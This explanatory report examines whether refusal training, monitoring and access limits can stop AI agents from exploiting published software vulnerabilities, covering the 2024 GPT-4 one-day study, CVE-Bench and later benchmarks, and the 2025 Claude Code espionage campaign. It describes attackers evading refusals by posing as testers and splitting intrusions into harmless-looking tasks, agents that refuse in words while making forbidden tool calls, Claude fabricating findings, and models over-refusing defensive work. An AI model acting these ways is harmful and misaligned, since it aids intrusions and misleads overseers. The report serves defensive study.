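# Whether access restrictions and safety training can stop AI agents from exploiting published software vulnerabilities

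## Published vulnerabilities, AI agents and the restrictions placed on them

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the software's owner did not allow, such as reading private files or running commands on the owner's server. An exploit is code, or a sequence of actions, that uses a vulnerability. Software makers who fix a vulnerability normally publish the fix and a description of the problem so that people who run the software know to update, but attackers read these publications too. Turning one into a working exploit used to take scarce specialists days or weeks. Language models can now do much of that work, in some tests within an hour.

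The companies behind the strongest models try to keep attackers from using them to exploit published vulnerabilities by training the models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how customers use them and limiting who gets the most capable versions. Other developers publish capable models that anyone can download and alter. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, cites analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in their operations.

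A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. An N-day, called a "one-day" in the 2024 research literature, is a vulnerability that is already public but still unpatched on some machines. N is the number of days since publication. N-day attacks happen during the patch gap, which is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users' machines.

### The life of a vulnerability

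In August 2026, a flaw in cohttp, a library that programs written in the OCaml language use to serve web pages, was reported, fixed and announced in under three weeks. The flaw let visitors fetch files from outside the folder that the server's owner had chosen to share. Someone found it with Claude Fable, a model made by the US company Anthropic, and reported it privately to the maintainers. The project then issued an advisory, a notice to users that lists the affected versions and the version that fixes them. OCaml Security Advisories' *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026) dates the private report to August 11, the public fix to August 14 and the corrected release to August 20.

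On August 29 the flaw was added to Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. OSV's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026) reproduces the full description: "The cohttp package before 6.3.0 for OCaml allows directory traversal." Installing the fix was the last and slowest step. After the entry appeared, Debian's *CVE-2026-82481*, the Linux distribution's tracking page for the flaw, still listed every Debian release as vulnerable.

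The patch gap opened on August 14 because the maintainers work in public and anyone could read the proposed fix six days before users could install a corrected release. Madhavapeddy, the maintainer who posted the fix for review, found requests probing for exactly this pattern in his own website's logs about ten minutes later (*Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, 2026). He infers that automated watchers follow public code repositories. This is plausible, but one server's log is weak evidence for it, since scanners have tried common flaws of this type on web servers for years.

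A patch shows attackers where the vulnerability is. Someone looking for a zero-day has to search a whole program, but an N-day attacker can compare the old version with the new one, see which lines changed, and work out what could go wrong before the change. This technique is called patch diffing. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) describes the patch as "a roadmap to the bug". Patch diffing also works on closed-source software, though it is harder because the attacker has to compare the compiled programs.

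Madhavapeddy thinks agents can build exploits from even less information. Before the fix was public, he pointed an agent at the affected code with a rough idea of the kind of error to look for. The agent found several related problems, and it built a working exploit against his own test server in under a minute. His title overstates this a little, because the "rumour" he supplied identified the right piece of code and the right type of error, which is a good deal more than most rumours contain.

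The makers of React, a widely used library for building web interfaces, handled a more serious flaw differently in late 2025. React (2025) received the report on November 29 and had a fix by December 1. The team then worked for two days with hosting companies on temporary protections, published the fix and the CVE together on December 3, and withheld further details until users had updated. This avoided the early leak that cohttp's open review had allowed, but the patch gap remained. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's computer emergency response centre, JPCERT/CC, describes a case in which several attackers used the flaw within a short period and caused separate incidents at once. Researchers trying to break the published fix also found two less severe vulnerabilities in the surrounding code. React (2025) announced these on December 11, and users who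 had already updated had to update again.

Fixes for even well-maintained software reach users late. Firefox updates itself, but the fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied were released a median of 19 days after they appeared in the public source code. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of their devices and forces a restart only on day 11. Medical devices and industrial controllers may have to wait for a fixed maintenance window. The volume of fixes adds to the delay. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reported that Microsoft fixed a record number of vulnerabilities, more than 600, in July 2026.

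Madhavapeddy cites industry figures in which the mean time from patch to first exploitation fell from about 63 days in 2018–19 to minus seven days in 2026. The mean is negative because attackers exploited many of the flaws as zero-days, before a patch existed. Faster patching cannot prevent those attacks, and the figures do not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not.

### Why makers keep publishing

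CERT/CC's *Public Awareness*, guidance from a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, advises software makers against silent fixes, which makers might ship without mentioning the flaw to avoid helping attackers. Installing a patch takes effort, and administrators often put it off unless they have a reason, which is often knowing that a vulnerability exists. Users are therefore far less likely to install a silent fix.

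Automated tools also depend on published vulnerability records. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) authorise software makers and other organisations to assign identifiers and publish these records. The US National Vulnerability Database takes in the records, and administrators use scanners that draw on the database to find which machines need a patch. A flaw without a CVE identifier can be missed at every one of these steps. The program acknowledges in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that any public discussion of vulnerabilities "may help a hacker", but holds that the benefits are greater.

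Secrecy would also hurt defenders more than capable attackers, because a silent fix gives defenders no warning, while a capable attacker can still reconstruct the flaw from the changed code. CERT/CC allows an exception where an exploit could endanger lives. Finders and vendors may then withhold a report until few vulnerable systems remain, provided there are no signs that anyone else knows about the flaw or is using it. An embargo, the agreed period of silence before a fix is ready, depends on the same condition. Valsorda (2026), a former head of security for the Go programming language, doubts that this condition still holds. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, he argues that attackers can ask their own model to find the flaw without waiting for anyone's report.

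### What an agent adds to a chatbot

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a command line and acting on the results. A chatbot only returns text, so if its exploit code is faulty, the user has to run the code, understand the failure and ask again. In the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, the agent had a command line, a text editor, the published fix and copies of the software from before and after it. It could write an input, run it, look at how the program failed and revise the input.

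An AI agent exploiting a published vulnerability usually aims first for a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the vulnerability, for instance by causing a crash, but does not yet give the attacker control. If the input crashes the old version of the software but not the repaired one, the agent has triggered the right flaw. Turning the proof of concept into a full exploit is a separate and often harder task. Running a real campaign is another, because attackers must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

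The number of attempts an agent can make matters as much as its skill. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An agent with a 5 percent chance per attempt therefore has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail at the same point every time. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) bases its argument on this arithmetic. Skilled labour was scarce, so attackers used to have to choose between a few valuable targets and crude attacks on many. An agent can try thousands of obscure systems at little extra cost, so its owner can profit even if few attempts succeed.

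### The same work for attack and defence

Defenders need the same skills that make these agents dangerous. Valsorda thinks that finding possible flaws has become easy and that the bottleneck is assessing which ones are real. A proof of concept settles whether a flaw exists, but somebody often has to build the exploit to learn how much damage the flaw could do or whether a firewall rule stops it. Specialists call this kind of work dual-use. Safeguards have little information for telling an attacker from a maintainer, because both can send the same request and want the same answer. The difference is whose machine the exploit will run against, which the request may not include.

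Claude Fable refused to examine Madhavapeddy's own library for him because he had no place in Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted-access programme. The agent that did the work ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured such refusals across 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned defensive competition. Models refused 12.2 percent of the requests overall, ranging from 6.6 percent for an open-source model to 19.5 percent for one built with an emphasis on safety. They refused 30.5 percent of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2 percent of requests with the same meaning and milder vocabulary. Explicit statements of authorisation did not remove the effect. There is some sense in this, because an attacker can type the same statement, but a safeguard that reacts to vocabulary hinders honest specialists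 and gives little protection against an attacker who picks other words.

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders should build strong offensive agents themselves, confine them to audited test environments, and pass on what they learn to agents that can only defend.

### Where the restrictions act

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. This builds a safeguard into the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves. The safeguard depends on the model recognising harm even in a jailbreak, which is any input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent (a universal jailbreak works across many requests). It also depends on the weights staying as the developer left them, because further training can remove the refusals at low cost.

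A developer can also filter exploit code and similar material out of the training data. This works only if the model's skill at exploiting vulnerabilities depends on that material and the model cannot pick it up later. Zhuo and colleagues argue that the skill comes largely from a general ability to reason about software, and it is hard to keep the material from an agent that can search the web.

The provider can run deployment controls around the model: monitoring, rate limits, account bans and classifiers. Classifiers are separate, smaller systems that read requests, outputs or the model's internal signals and flag or block misuse. These controls work only if every request passes through machines the provider controls and the provider can detect misuse from what it sees, even when an attacker spreads the work over many harmless-looking steps or several accounts.

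Other measures restrict who can use a model. A developer can withhold a model from the public entirely, but this works only while no one else offers a comparable one, and the developer must also guard against theft and leaks. Trusted access gives verified users a model with fewer restrictions than the public version. It requires identity checks that attackers cannot pass, accounts that they cannot steal, and admission rules broad enough to include the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software.

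Withholding a model's weights, or parameters, is a separate decision, since a company can sell use of the model from its own servers without releasing them. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model privately and modify it. Keeping weights closed protects against misuse only if every developer with a similarly capable model does the same and nobody steals a copy. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a single release matters so much because the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and because users can often reverse the refusal training that remains.

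The last two measures, limiting what is published about a flaw and patching it faster, do not need any AI developer's consent. Withholding details works if they stay secret until a fix is ready and if the fix itself does not reveal the flaw. Faster patching requires software makers who can test and release a sound fix quickly, and machines that install it automatically. Makers can combine the two measures by preparing protections before they announce a flaw, as React did with its hosting companies and as the coalition in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* did for flaws in the programming language PHP in 2026. A patched machine resists the exploit whichever model wrote it. Google can send updates directly to Chrome users, but Madhavapeddy points out that the maintainers of a library cannot do the same, because they do not control the machines on which it runs.

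### Four meanings of "prevent"

In the strictest sense, to "stop" an attack is to make it impossible. A restriction on models would then have to leave attackers no usable jailbreak and no substitute model, and one successful attack would disprove the claim that it stops them. AISI, writing about open-weight models, accepts that no current approach guarantees safety. Installing the patch comes closest to making an attack impossible, but only for one flaw on one machine.

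Delaying an attack is a more modest aim, but it can still be very valuable. Defenders have a head start while they have a capability that attackers cannot yet get without safeguards. AISI calls this preparation time and estimates the lag of leading open-weight models at four to seven months. The value of that time depends on how much defenders patch, and the delay prevents nothing if nobody updates their machines.

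A measure can also make attacks more expensive. Suppose an attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and brings the attacker *G*. The attack is profitable as long as *pG* is greater than *c*. A safeguard that halves the success rate will therefore deter an attacker who was barely breaking even, but will have little effect on one whose expected gain is a hundred times the cost. Bans and refusals count as prevention in this sense if they make attacks unprofitable for enough attackers, even though determined ones get through.

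Finally, "stop" can mean that a provider or a target detects an attack and interrupts it. Success then depends on how far the attack gets before someone intervenes. Whoever intervenes must be able to see the activity and cut it off. A provider can do this for its own customers, but not when someone runs a downloaded model on a private machine. In that case, only the target's defences remain.

Claude Fable's refusal to help Madhavapeddy scores poorly on three of these counts. It did not make the exploit impossible, he only had to switch to another model, and any delay was too short for him to record. If he had been an attacker, the refusal might have alerted Anthropic to a suspicious account, but Anthropic would not have seen what he did next.

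## The 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 exploited published vulnerabilities

In April 2024, four researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign gave an AI agent the public descriptions of 15 known vulnerabilities and told it to exploit them. The agent exploited 13 when it ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, and none when it ran on any of the nine other models they tried. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) used flaws in real software, whereas earlier work had mostly used practice targets. The result raised the question of whether one company could prevent such attacks by restricting one model.

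### Fifteen flaws and a 91-line agent

The researchers took 14 of the 15 flaws from the CVE catalogue and the other from an academic paper on databases that mishandle simultaneous requests, a weakness that had cost a cryptocurrency exchange $50 million. They kept only flaws they could reproduce, which ruled out closed-source software and many open-source cases with vague descriptions or broken dependencies. Most of the 15 were in web applications. Eight were rated high or critical in severity, and 11 had become public after GPT-4's training data ended. All tests ran in an isolated environment so that no real users were at risk.

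The agent was a 91-line program that ran the model in a ReAct loop, in which the model reasons about the situation before each action. The model could use a browser, a command line, web search and a file editor, and could run code. In a detailed prompt, which they did not publish, the researchers told the model to be creative, keep going and try different approaches. The agent involved so little specialised engineering that its skill had to come from the model, the prompt or what the model found online.

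The researchers ran the agent five times on each flaw and checked by hand whether the exploit had worked. The well-known figure of 87 percent is the share of flaws that GPT-4 exploited at least once in five attempts. A single attempt succeeded 40 percent of the time. If all the flaws had been equally hard and the attempts independent, five attempts would have exploited 92 percent of them, so repetition alone would produce about the reported result.

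The agent failed on two flaws. It could not navigate a web application that relied heavily on JavaScript, and the detailed description of the other flaw was in Chinese, which may have confused an agent prompted in English. Neither failure had much to do with the difficulty of the flaw. An attempt cost $3.52 on average, or $8.80 per successful exploit. The researchers estimated that a human expert would cost $25, assuming half an hour of work.

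The nine models that failed were GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. Two widely used vulnerability scanners, ZAP and Metasploit, also found nothing, although the researchers could not run them on every flaw. ITPro's *AI's use as a hacking tool has been overhyped* notes that the researchers had no access to Claude 3 or Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4's commercial rivals. The experiment therefore shows that the open-weight models of the time were far behind GPT-4, but not that GPT-4 was the only model able to exploit the vulnerabilities.

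### What the public description contributed

When the researchers then withheld the CVE descriptions from GPT-4, its success rate fell from 87 percent to 7 percent, or one flaw out of 15. The agent took nearly as many actions without the descriptions as with them, an average of 21.3 compared with 24.3, but many were misdirected. It typically chose one type of attack and tried variations of it without going back to consider another.

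Without the description, GPT-4 identified the right vulnerability in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of them. The description therefore seems to have helped the agent find the vulnerability and also provided details it needed to exploit it. On this evidence, a software maker who withheld the description would have made the agent's task much harder.

That protection weakened when researchers organised the same model into a team. A follow-up by the same group, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2026), describes using one GPT-4 agent to explore a website and plan, and others that each specialised in one type of attack. Without descriptions of the flaws, the team exploited 42 percent of 14 web flaws within five attempts. The paper's first version, covered in IT Brew's *Teams of GPT-4 agents prove adept at autonomously exploiting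 zero days* (2024), had reported 53 percent of 15. A single agent given the description did 1.8 times as well as the team, so publication still helped attackers considerably.

### What the researchers did about the risk

Fang and colleagues told OpenAI about their findings before publication. OpenAI asked them not to release their prompts publicly, and they agreed to share them only on request. This did little to stop others from rebuilding the agent, because the paper describes the framework and the tools, and a competent programmer could write a similar 91-line agent. The paper does not test any safeguard or propose a specific one. It ends by asking security specialists and AI companies to think carefully about using agents in defence and about deploying them widely.

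Daniel Kang, the senior researcher, told Dark Reading (*GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories*, 2024) that he was not sure the case studies would help anyone stop threats, and he advised organisations to follow security best practices. He added that the agent could do nothing that an expert human could not. According to Adams (2024), in *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites*, Kang also suggested a "two-tiered approach", with a limited model for the public and a less censored one for authorised developers only. This is a basic form of trusted access, but Kang did not say who would authorise the developers or how.

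Refusal training does not seem to have hindered GPT-4. The paper reports no refusals and describes no attempt to bypass the model's safeguards, a line of research it calls "orthogonal" to its own. The lack of reported refusals is weak evidence of how often GPT-4 refused, since the researchers did not count refusals and their unpublished prompt may have made them less likely. But even if GPT-4 refused some requests, it still exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities through OpenAI's ordinary developer service.

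In the follow-up, the open-weight models refused more often. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B refused 31 percent of the time, and neither it nor the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 exploited any vulnerabilities. Refusals alone cannot explain Llama's result, because it also failed in the 69 percent of cases where it did not refuse. Zhu and colleagues observed that these models often repeated the same incorrect approach.

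Kang also criticised the pre-release tests from which AI companies had concluded that their models were no better than automatic scanners at finding vulnerabilities. Kang told IT Brew that this was true only of chatbots, which rely on a person to describe what is on the website. A company that tests only a chatbot before deciding on its safeguards will underestimate what customers can do once they connect the model to tools.

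### The dispute over what GPT-4 had done

*No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024) appeared within days of the press coverage and was the most detailed criticism. Rohlf found public exploits, most only a few lines long, for 11 of the flaws. The National Vulnerability Database linked to these exploits, and the agent could search the web. Rohlf concludes that GPT-4 was probably finding and assembling existing code. When he gave GPT-4 one of the descriptions without web access, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contain.

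If Rohlf is right, the description may have helped GPT-4 mainly by telling it which exploit to look up. That would be a less impressive explanation for the fall from 87 to 7 percent when the description was withheld. The researchers released no logs, code or data that would settle the question.

But copying cannot explain all of the successes. Rohlf found no public exploit for four of the 15 flaws, and GPT-4 failed on only two of the 15, so it must have exploited at least two of those four. The follow-up is better evidence because all of its flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the researchers checked that the agents did not look them up.

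Whether the agent wrote the exploit or found it online greatly affects how useful it is to restrict GPT-4. If a working exploit was already online, a refusal would have stopped only attackers who could not run it themselves. The distinction matters little to the owner of an unpatched server, since attackers can search the web too.

Other critics doubted that the agent was autonomous. In an interview with Gregory (2024) for IBM, Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology described language models as a "co-pilot for hacking" and wondered whether the agent had worked without human intervention. People chose the targets and supplied the vulnerability descriptions, but the agent carried out the attacks itself. One successful attack took 100 steps, 70 of them to navigate the website.

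The sample was small. Even if the 15 flaws had been chosen at random, 13 successes with the description would be compatible with a true success rate of about 62 to 96 percent, and one success without it with a rate of about 1 to 30 percent. These ranges do not overlap, so the evidence that the description helps is much stronger than the evidence for either percentage. The flaws were not chosen at random, however, and flaws that are easy to reproduce may also be easy to exploit.

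### CVE-Bench and later tests

The same group then built a larger and stricter test and published its code. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025), in *CVE-Bench*, collected 40 vulnerabilities in open-source web applications, all rated critical and all published within six weeks in May and June 2024. In the one-day setting the agent receives the published description, and in the zero-day setting it receives only the task. To succeed, it must achieve one of eight effects:

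- make the website unresponsive
- read files on the server
- create a file on the server
- read the database
- change the database
- log in as the administrator
- raise an ordinary user's privileges
- make the server contact a forbidden address

A program inside the test environment checks the outcome, so no human has to judge it. The researchers also confirmed that every flaw was exploitable by reproducing a working exploit for it. This took 5 to 24 hours per flaw, including setting up the application, so their earlier estimate of half an hour for a human expert was probably too low.

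Three agents running on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, did badly. The paper's abstract gives the best result as 13 percent, but its results section gives 25 percent for the one-day setting. A table of published scores in *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists 12.5 percent, or five of the 40 flaws. One agent did better without the descriptions than with them because it found simpler flaws in the same applications, and the grader counted those as successes too.

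CVE-Bench, a newer test, supports the critics on an important point. It showed that even with a later model, agents failed to exploit most critical flaws in web applications, whereas Dark Reading had reported that GPT-4 agents could exploit "most public vulnerabilities affecting real-world systems".

By 2026, studies used much larger samples. In *FORGE* (2026), agents attempted 603 CVEs at an average cost of $1.50. They at least triggered the flaw in 67.8 percent of them but achieved full compromise in only 33 cases. The targets were applications that the system had generated to reproduce each flaw, and these may be easier to attack than the original software.

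The complaint about simple web flaws is also much weaker now. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests agents on vulnerabilities in much harder targets, including the Linux kernel and the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120, while every other model in the original comparison exploited fewer than 15. In a separate test by Anthropic, Mythos Preview built working exploits from eight of 18 Firefox patches.

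### From one capable model to many

Scores on CVE-Bench rose from 13 percent to nearly perfect in about a year and a half. *CyberEvolver* lists 90 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, on the first version of the benchmark. A second version corrected grading faults that auditors had found. In *DoGNAVY-Exploit*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave the vulnerability descriptions to a team of agents running on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and the team solved all 40 CVE-Bench tasks. On Cybench, a separate set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, GLM-5.2 solved 33 with a plain ReAct agent, the same kind of loop that the Illinois researchers used in 2024. The CVE-Bench scores may overstate the progress somewhat, because the flaws date from 2024 and newer models' training data may include exploits for them.

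Evidence from real software supports the same conclusion. In *SoK*, a review of published evidence on AI and vulnerability research, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found that by October 2025 agents could discover, confirm and patch real vulnerabilities without human intervention. Within months, open-weight models could also discover and confirm vulnerabilities, and confirming one can include building a working exploit. The researchers also compared a decade of public records and found no noticeable change so far in the time between disclosure and attack. That finding is hard to reconcile with the industry averages Madhavapeddy cites, though those averages include flaws that attackers exploited before a patch existed.

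In April 2024, OpenAI could have kept most attackers from using AI to exploit published vulnerabilities by withholding GPT-4, provided the makers of its untested rivals did the same. Anyone without access would have been left with open-weight models that failed on all 15 flaws. Kang's two-tiered approach relied on the same gap between closed and downloadable models. Today, an attacker whom OpenAI turns away can download GLM-5.2 instead.

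## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its coding agent, Claude Code. Its investigators concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using it to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that November. The Illinois researchers had not counted GPT-4's refusals, and their agent attacked only test systems. Here, real attackers faced a model that Anthropic had trained extensively to refuse harmful work, on a service that Anthropic monitored.

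### What the attackers and the agent did

The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions but did not name the victims or the vulnerabilities, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the flaws were N-days. The campaign is therefore better evidence about safeguards than about the patch gap. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Congress that the attackers had applied existing methods at scale and invented nothing fundamentally new (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

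The attackers built a framework that handed tasks to many copies of Claude and tracked the results. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and, according to a shorter Anthropic summary, made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. They approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen passwords to get further into the network, and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator.

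Anthropic derived the percentage from the pace, volume and pattern of requests. Those records would not show the time people spent building the framework or checking results elsewhere, so the human share may have been larger. The percentage is also a poor measure of how much the people mattered, because an operator who approves each escalation does little of the work but controls whether the intrusion goes ahead.

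The operators had good reason to check Claude's results, because it frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle is small when results are easy to test, as passwords and exploits usually are, and it will shrink as models become more reliable.

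### Why refusals held less well than in a chat

The attackers got past Claude's refusal training by posing as staff of a legitimate security firm doing defensive tests and by dividing the intrusions into small tasks that looked harmless. Security staff also scan networks, test passwords and search databases as part of their work. Each copy of Claude received one piece of the job without the context that would have shown its purpose. Someone directing an agent through a long task only has to ask for the next step, so they can hide a purpose that asking a chatbot for a plan to rob a company would reveal.

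Training models to refuse more of these steps would hurt defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* analysed a defensive competition in which models refused 43.8 percent of requests for help securing a system's settings and 34.3 percent of requests to analyse malicious software. It also tested how well refusals could be predicted, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A predictor that used the overall meaning of a request scored 0.83, while one that used attack-related keywords and statements of authorisation scored 0.57. The models therefore seem to refuse requests that resemble harmful material in meaning, and attack and defence share most of their subject matter.

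A model also has no reliable way to check who it is working for. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents refuse an attack when the target should make them stop. They asked eight models from US companies to carry out 20 web attacks, five times each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time when the target was a bare practice server that appeared under a real organisation's web address. It never refused when shown real government, healthcare, power and transport websites, which were more alarming targets and to which the researchers had added vulnerable pages in a test environment.

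Six of the eight models refused at most 5 percent of the realistic tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused the most, at 62 percent. Agents looked into what the target was and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs. Jones and colleagues ran every model in OpenAI's agent software, which may have favoured OpenAI's two models, the only ones with meaningful refusal rates.

Refusals weaken in agents even when the request is openly harmful. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests in a chat and in settings with tools. The requests came from AgentHarm, a public collection of harmful tasks for agents. In one setting, the models could see the relevant tools but were told to answer in words. In another, they were told to carry out the request with the tools.

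| Model | Refused in chat | Refused with tools visible | Refused when told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

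Refusal rates fell in every model, by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points. Instructions that described the model as an agent, without giving it any tools, made little difference. Rodríguez and colleagues examined the models' internal activity and found that it distinguished harmful from harmless requests both with and without tools. With tools, however, the signal of harm had to be considerably stronger before the model refused.

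These were fairly small open-weight models, and Claude may behave differently. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in 17,420 runs of simulated tasks from six fields, such as pharmaceuticals, finance and law. All six sometimes refused in words while also making the forbidden tool call. Even when models were instructed to check that each action was authorised, this happened 219 times, in a few percent of those runs. A reviewer who read only the model's final answer would have counted these runs as safe.

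Better training could narrow this gap. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, found that between 10 and 52 percent of the harmful requests that five models refused in chat led to unsafe tool calls. Explicit safety instructions cut the rate from 25 to 3 percent for one model, but only from 63 to 39 percent for another. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that further training on written refusals, without tools, reduced harmful tool calls by 20 to 62 percentage points in three models but did not work cleanly on others.

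The espionage campaign also exposed a problem that such training cannot solve. The test requests were obviously harmful, so a model had enough information to refuse them. The campaign's operators had removed that information from each task they gave Claude. Even a model that refused as reliably with tools as in a chat would have had little reason to refuse a routine scan for a supposed security firm.

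### What monitoring saw, and when

Anthropic could monitor activity across accounts and sessions, which no single copy of Claude could do. Its detection systems include classifiers and rules that search for known patterns, and one of them raised an alert that led to an immediate human investigation. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection. Claude's speed and persistence were useful to its operators but also made them conspicuous. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first reported thousands per second and corrected the figure a day later.)

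Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken so long. Graham answered that the attackers had hidden where their traffic came from, deceived the model, and split the work into parts that looked benign on their own. They had spread those parts over many accounts.

Two weeks is long compared with the attacks themselves. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude needed two to six hours to log in to a victim's database, copy its contents and sort them by intelligence value. Michael Coates, a former security chief at Twitter, cited Verizon figures to the House Committee on Homeland Security showing that attackers can begin mass exploitation of vulnerabilities on the US government's known-exploited list in a median of five days. A provider that took two weeks to notice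 an N-day campaign would often be too late to protect the first victims.

Banning the accounts did not necessarily remove the attackers from networks they had already entered. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed lasting access to other teams. Its warnings to victims may therefore have mattered more than the bans, since only the victims could remove that access. Most of the attempted intrusions failed, but Anthropic does not explain why. The targets' own defences or Claude's mistakes may have been responsible, so the failures do not show that Anthropic's safeguards worked.

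This was prevention in the sense of interrupting an attack, and it was possible only because the attackers used Anthropic's own service.

### Doubts about the evidence

Security researchers objected that they could not check Anthropic's account, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Anthropic had not named the attackers' tools or published indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses or file fingerprints that defenders can search for in their own systems. Volexity, a security company, had published such details a month earlier, when it reported that another group linked to China was using language models. Experts cited in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* thought Anthropic had probably played down the humans' role.

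Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that regulators would eliminate open-source models. Both companies had an interest in the question, since Meta published open-source models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

Anthropic came closest to replying in Graham's December testimony. He said that the company had shared technical indicators with partners, including other AI developers. He also said that its evidence for blaming China included the network that hid the attackers' traffic, targets that matched known Chinese interests, and operators who kept to the Chinese working day, with lunch breaks and national holidays. His account of the sharing answers the charge that Anthropic gave defenders nothing, but the public still cannot verify the attribution. The lunch breaks may also partly support the sceptics, since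 they suggest that the operators were closely involved.

The doubts are mainly about how autonomous the campaign was and who ran it. Anthropic sells AI models, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise how capable they are, but much less reason to invent a failure of its own safeguards. Its account is therefore most believable where it reports that the attackers got past Claude's refusals and that Anthropic detected the campaign after the first attacks, which are also the findings that matter most here.

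### Whether detection has become faster

Anthropic said in June 2026 that it had banned 832 accounts for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through automated safeguards and human investigations, and used the results to update its classifiers. It concluded that the most dangerous users are now distinguished by how they organise the work of AI agents rather than by their technical skill. This favours monitoring whole patterns of use. But the number of banned accounts does not measure how many attackers went unnoticed or how long it took to ban each account.

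Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This time the company listed indicators of compromise for several groups. The method it had described in November 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, targeted roughly 50 organisations. The group also had Claude search for new vulnerabilities around the clock, and one search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

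Some of these operations lasted longer than the two weeks detection took in 2025. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used an API key stolen from a victim to attack other organisations for about three weeks. An API key is a secret code that gives software access to a customer's paid account. A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties and media. Stolen keys make detection harder because the attacker's requests appear under a legitimate customer's name, mixed with that customer's own. Checking customers' identities at sign-up does not help here, because the customer is genuine.

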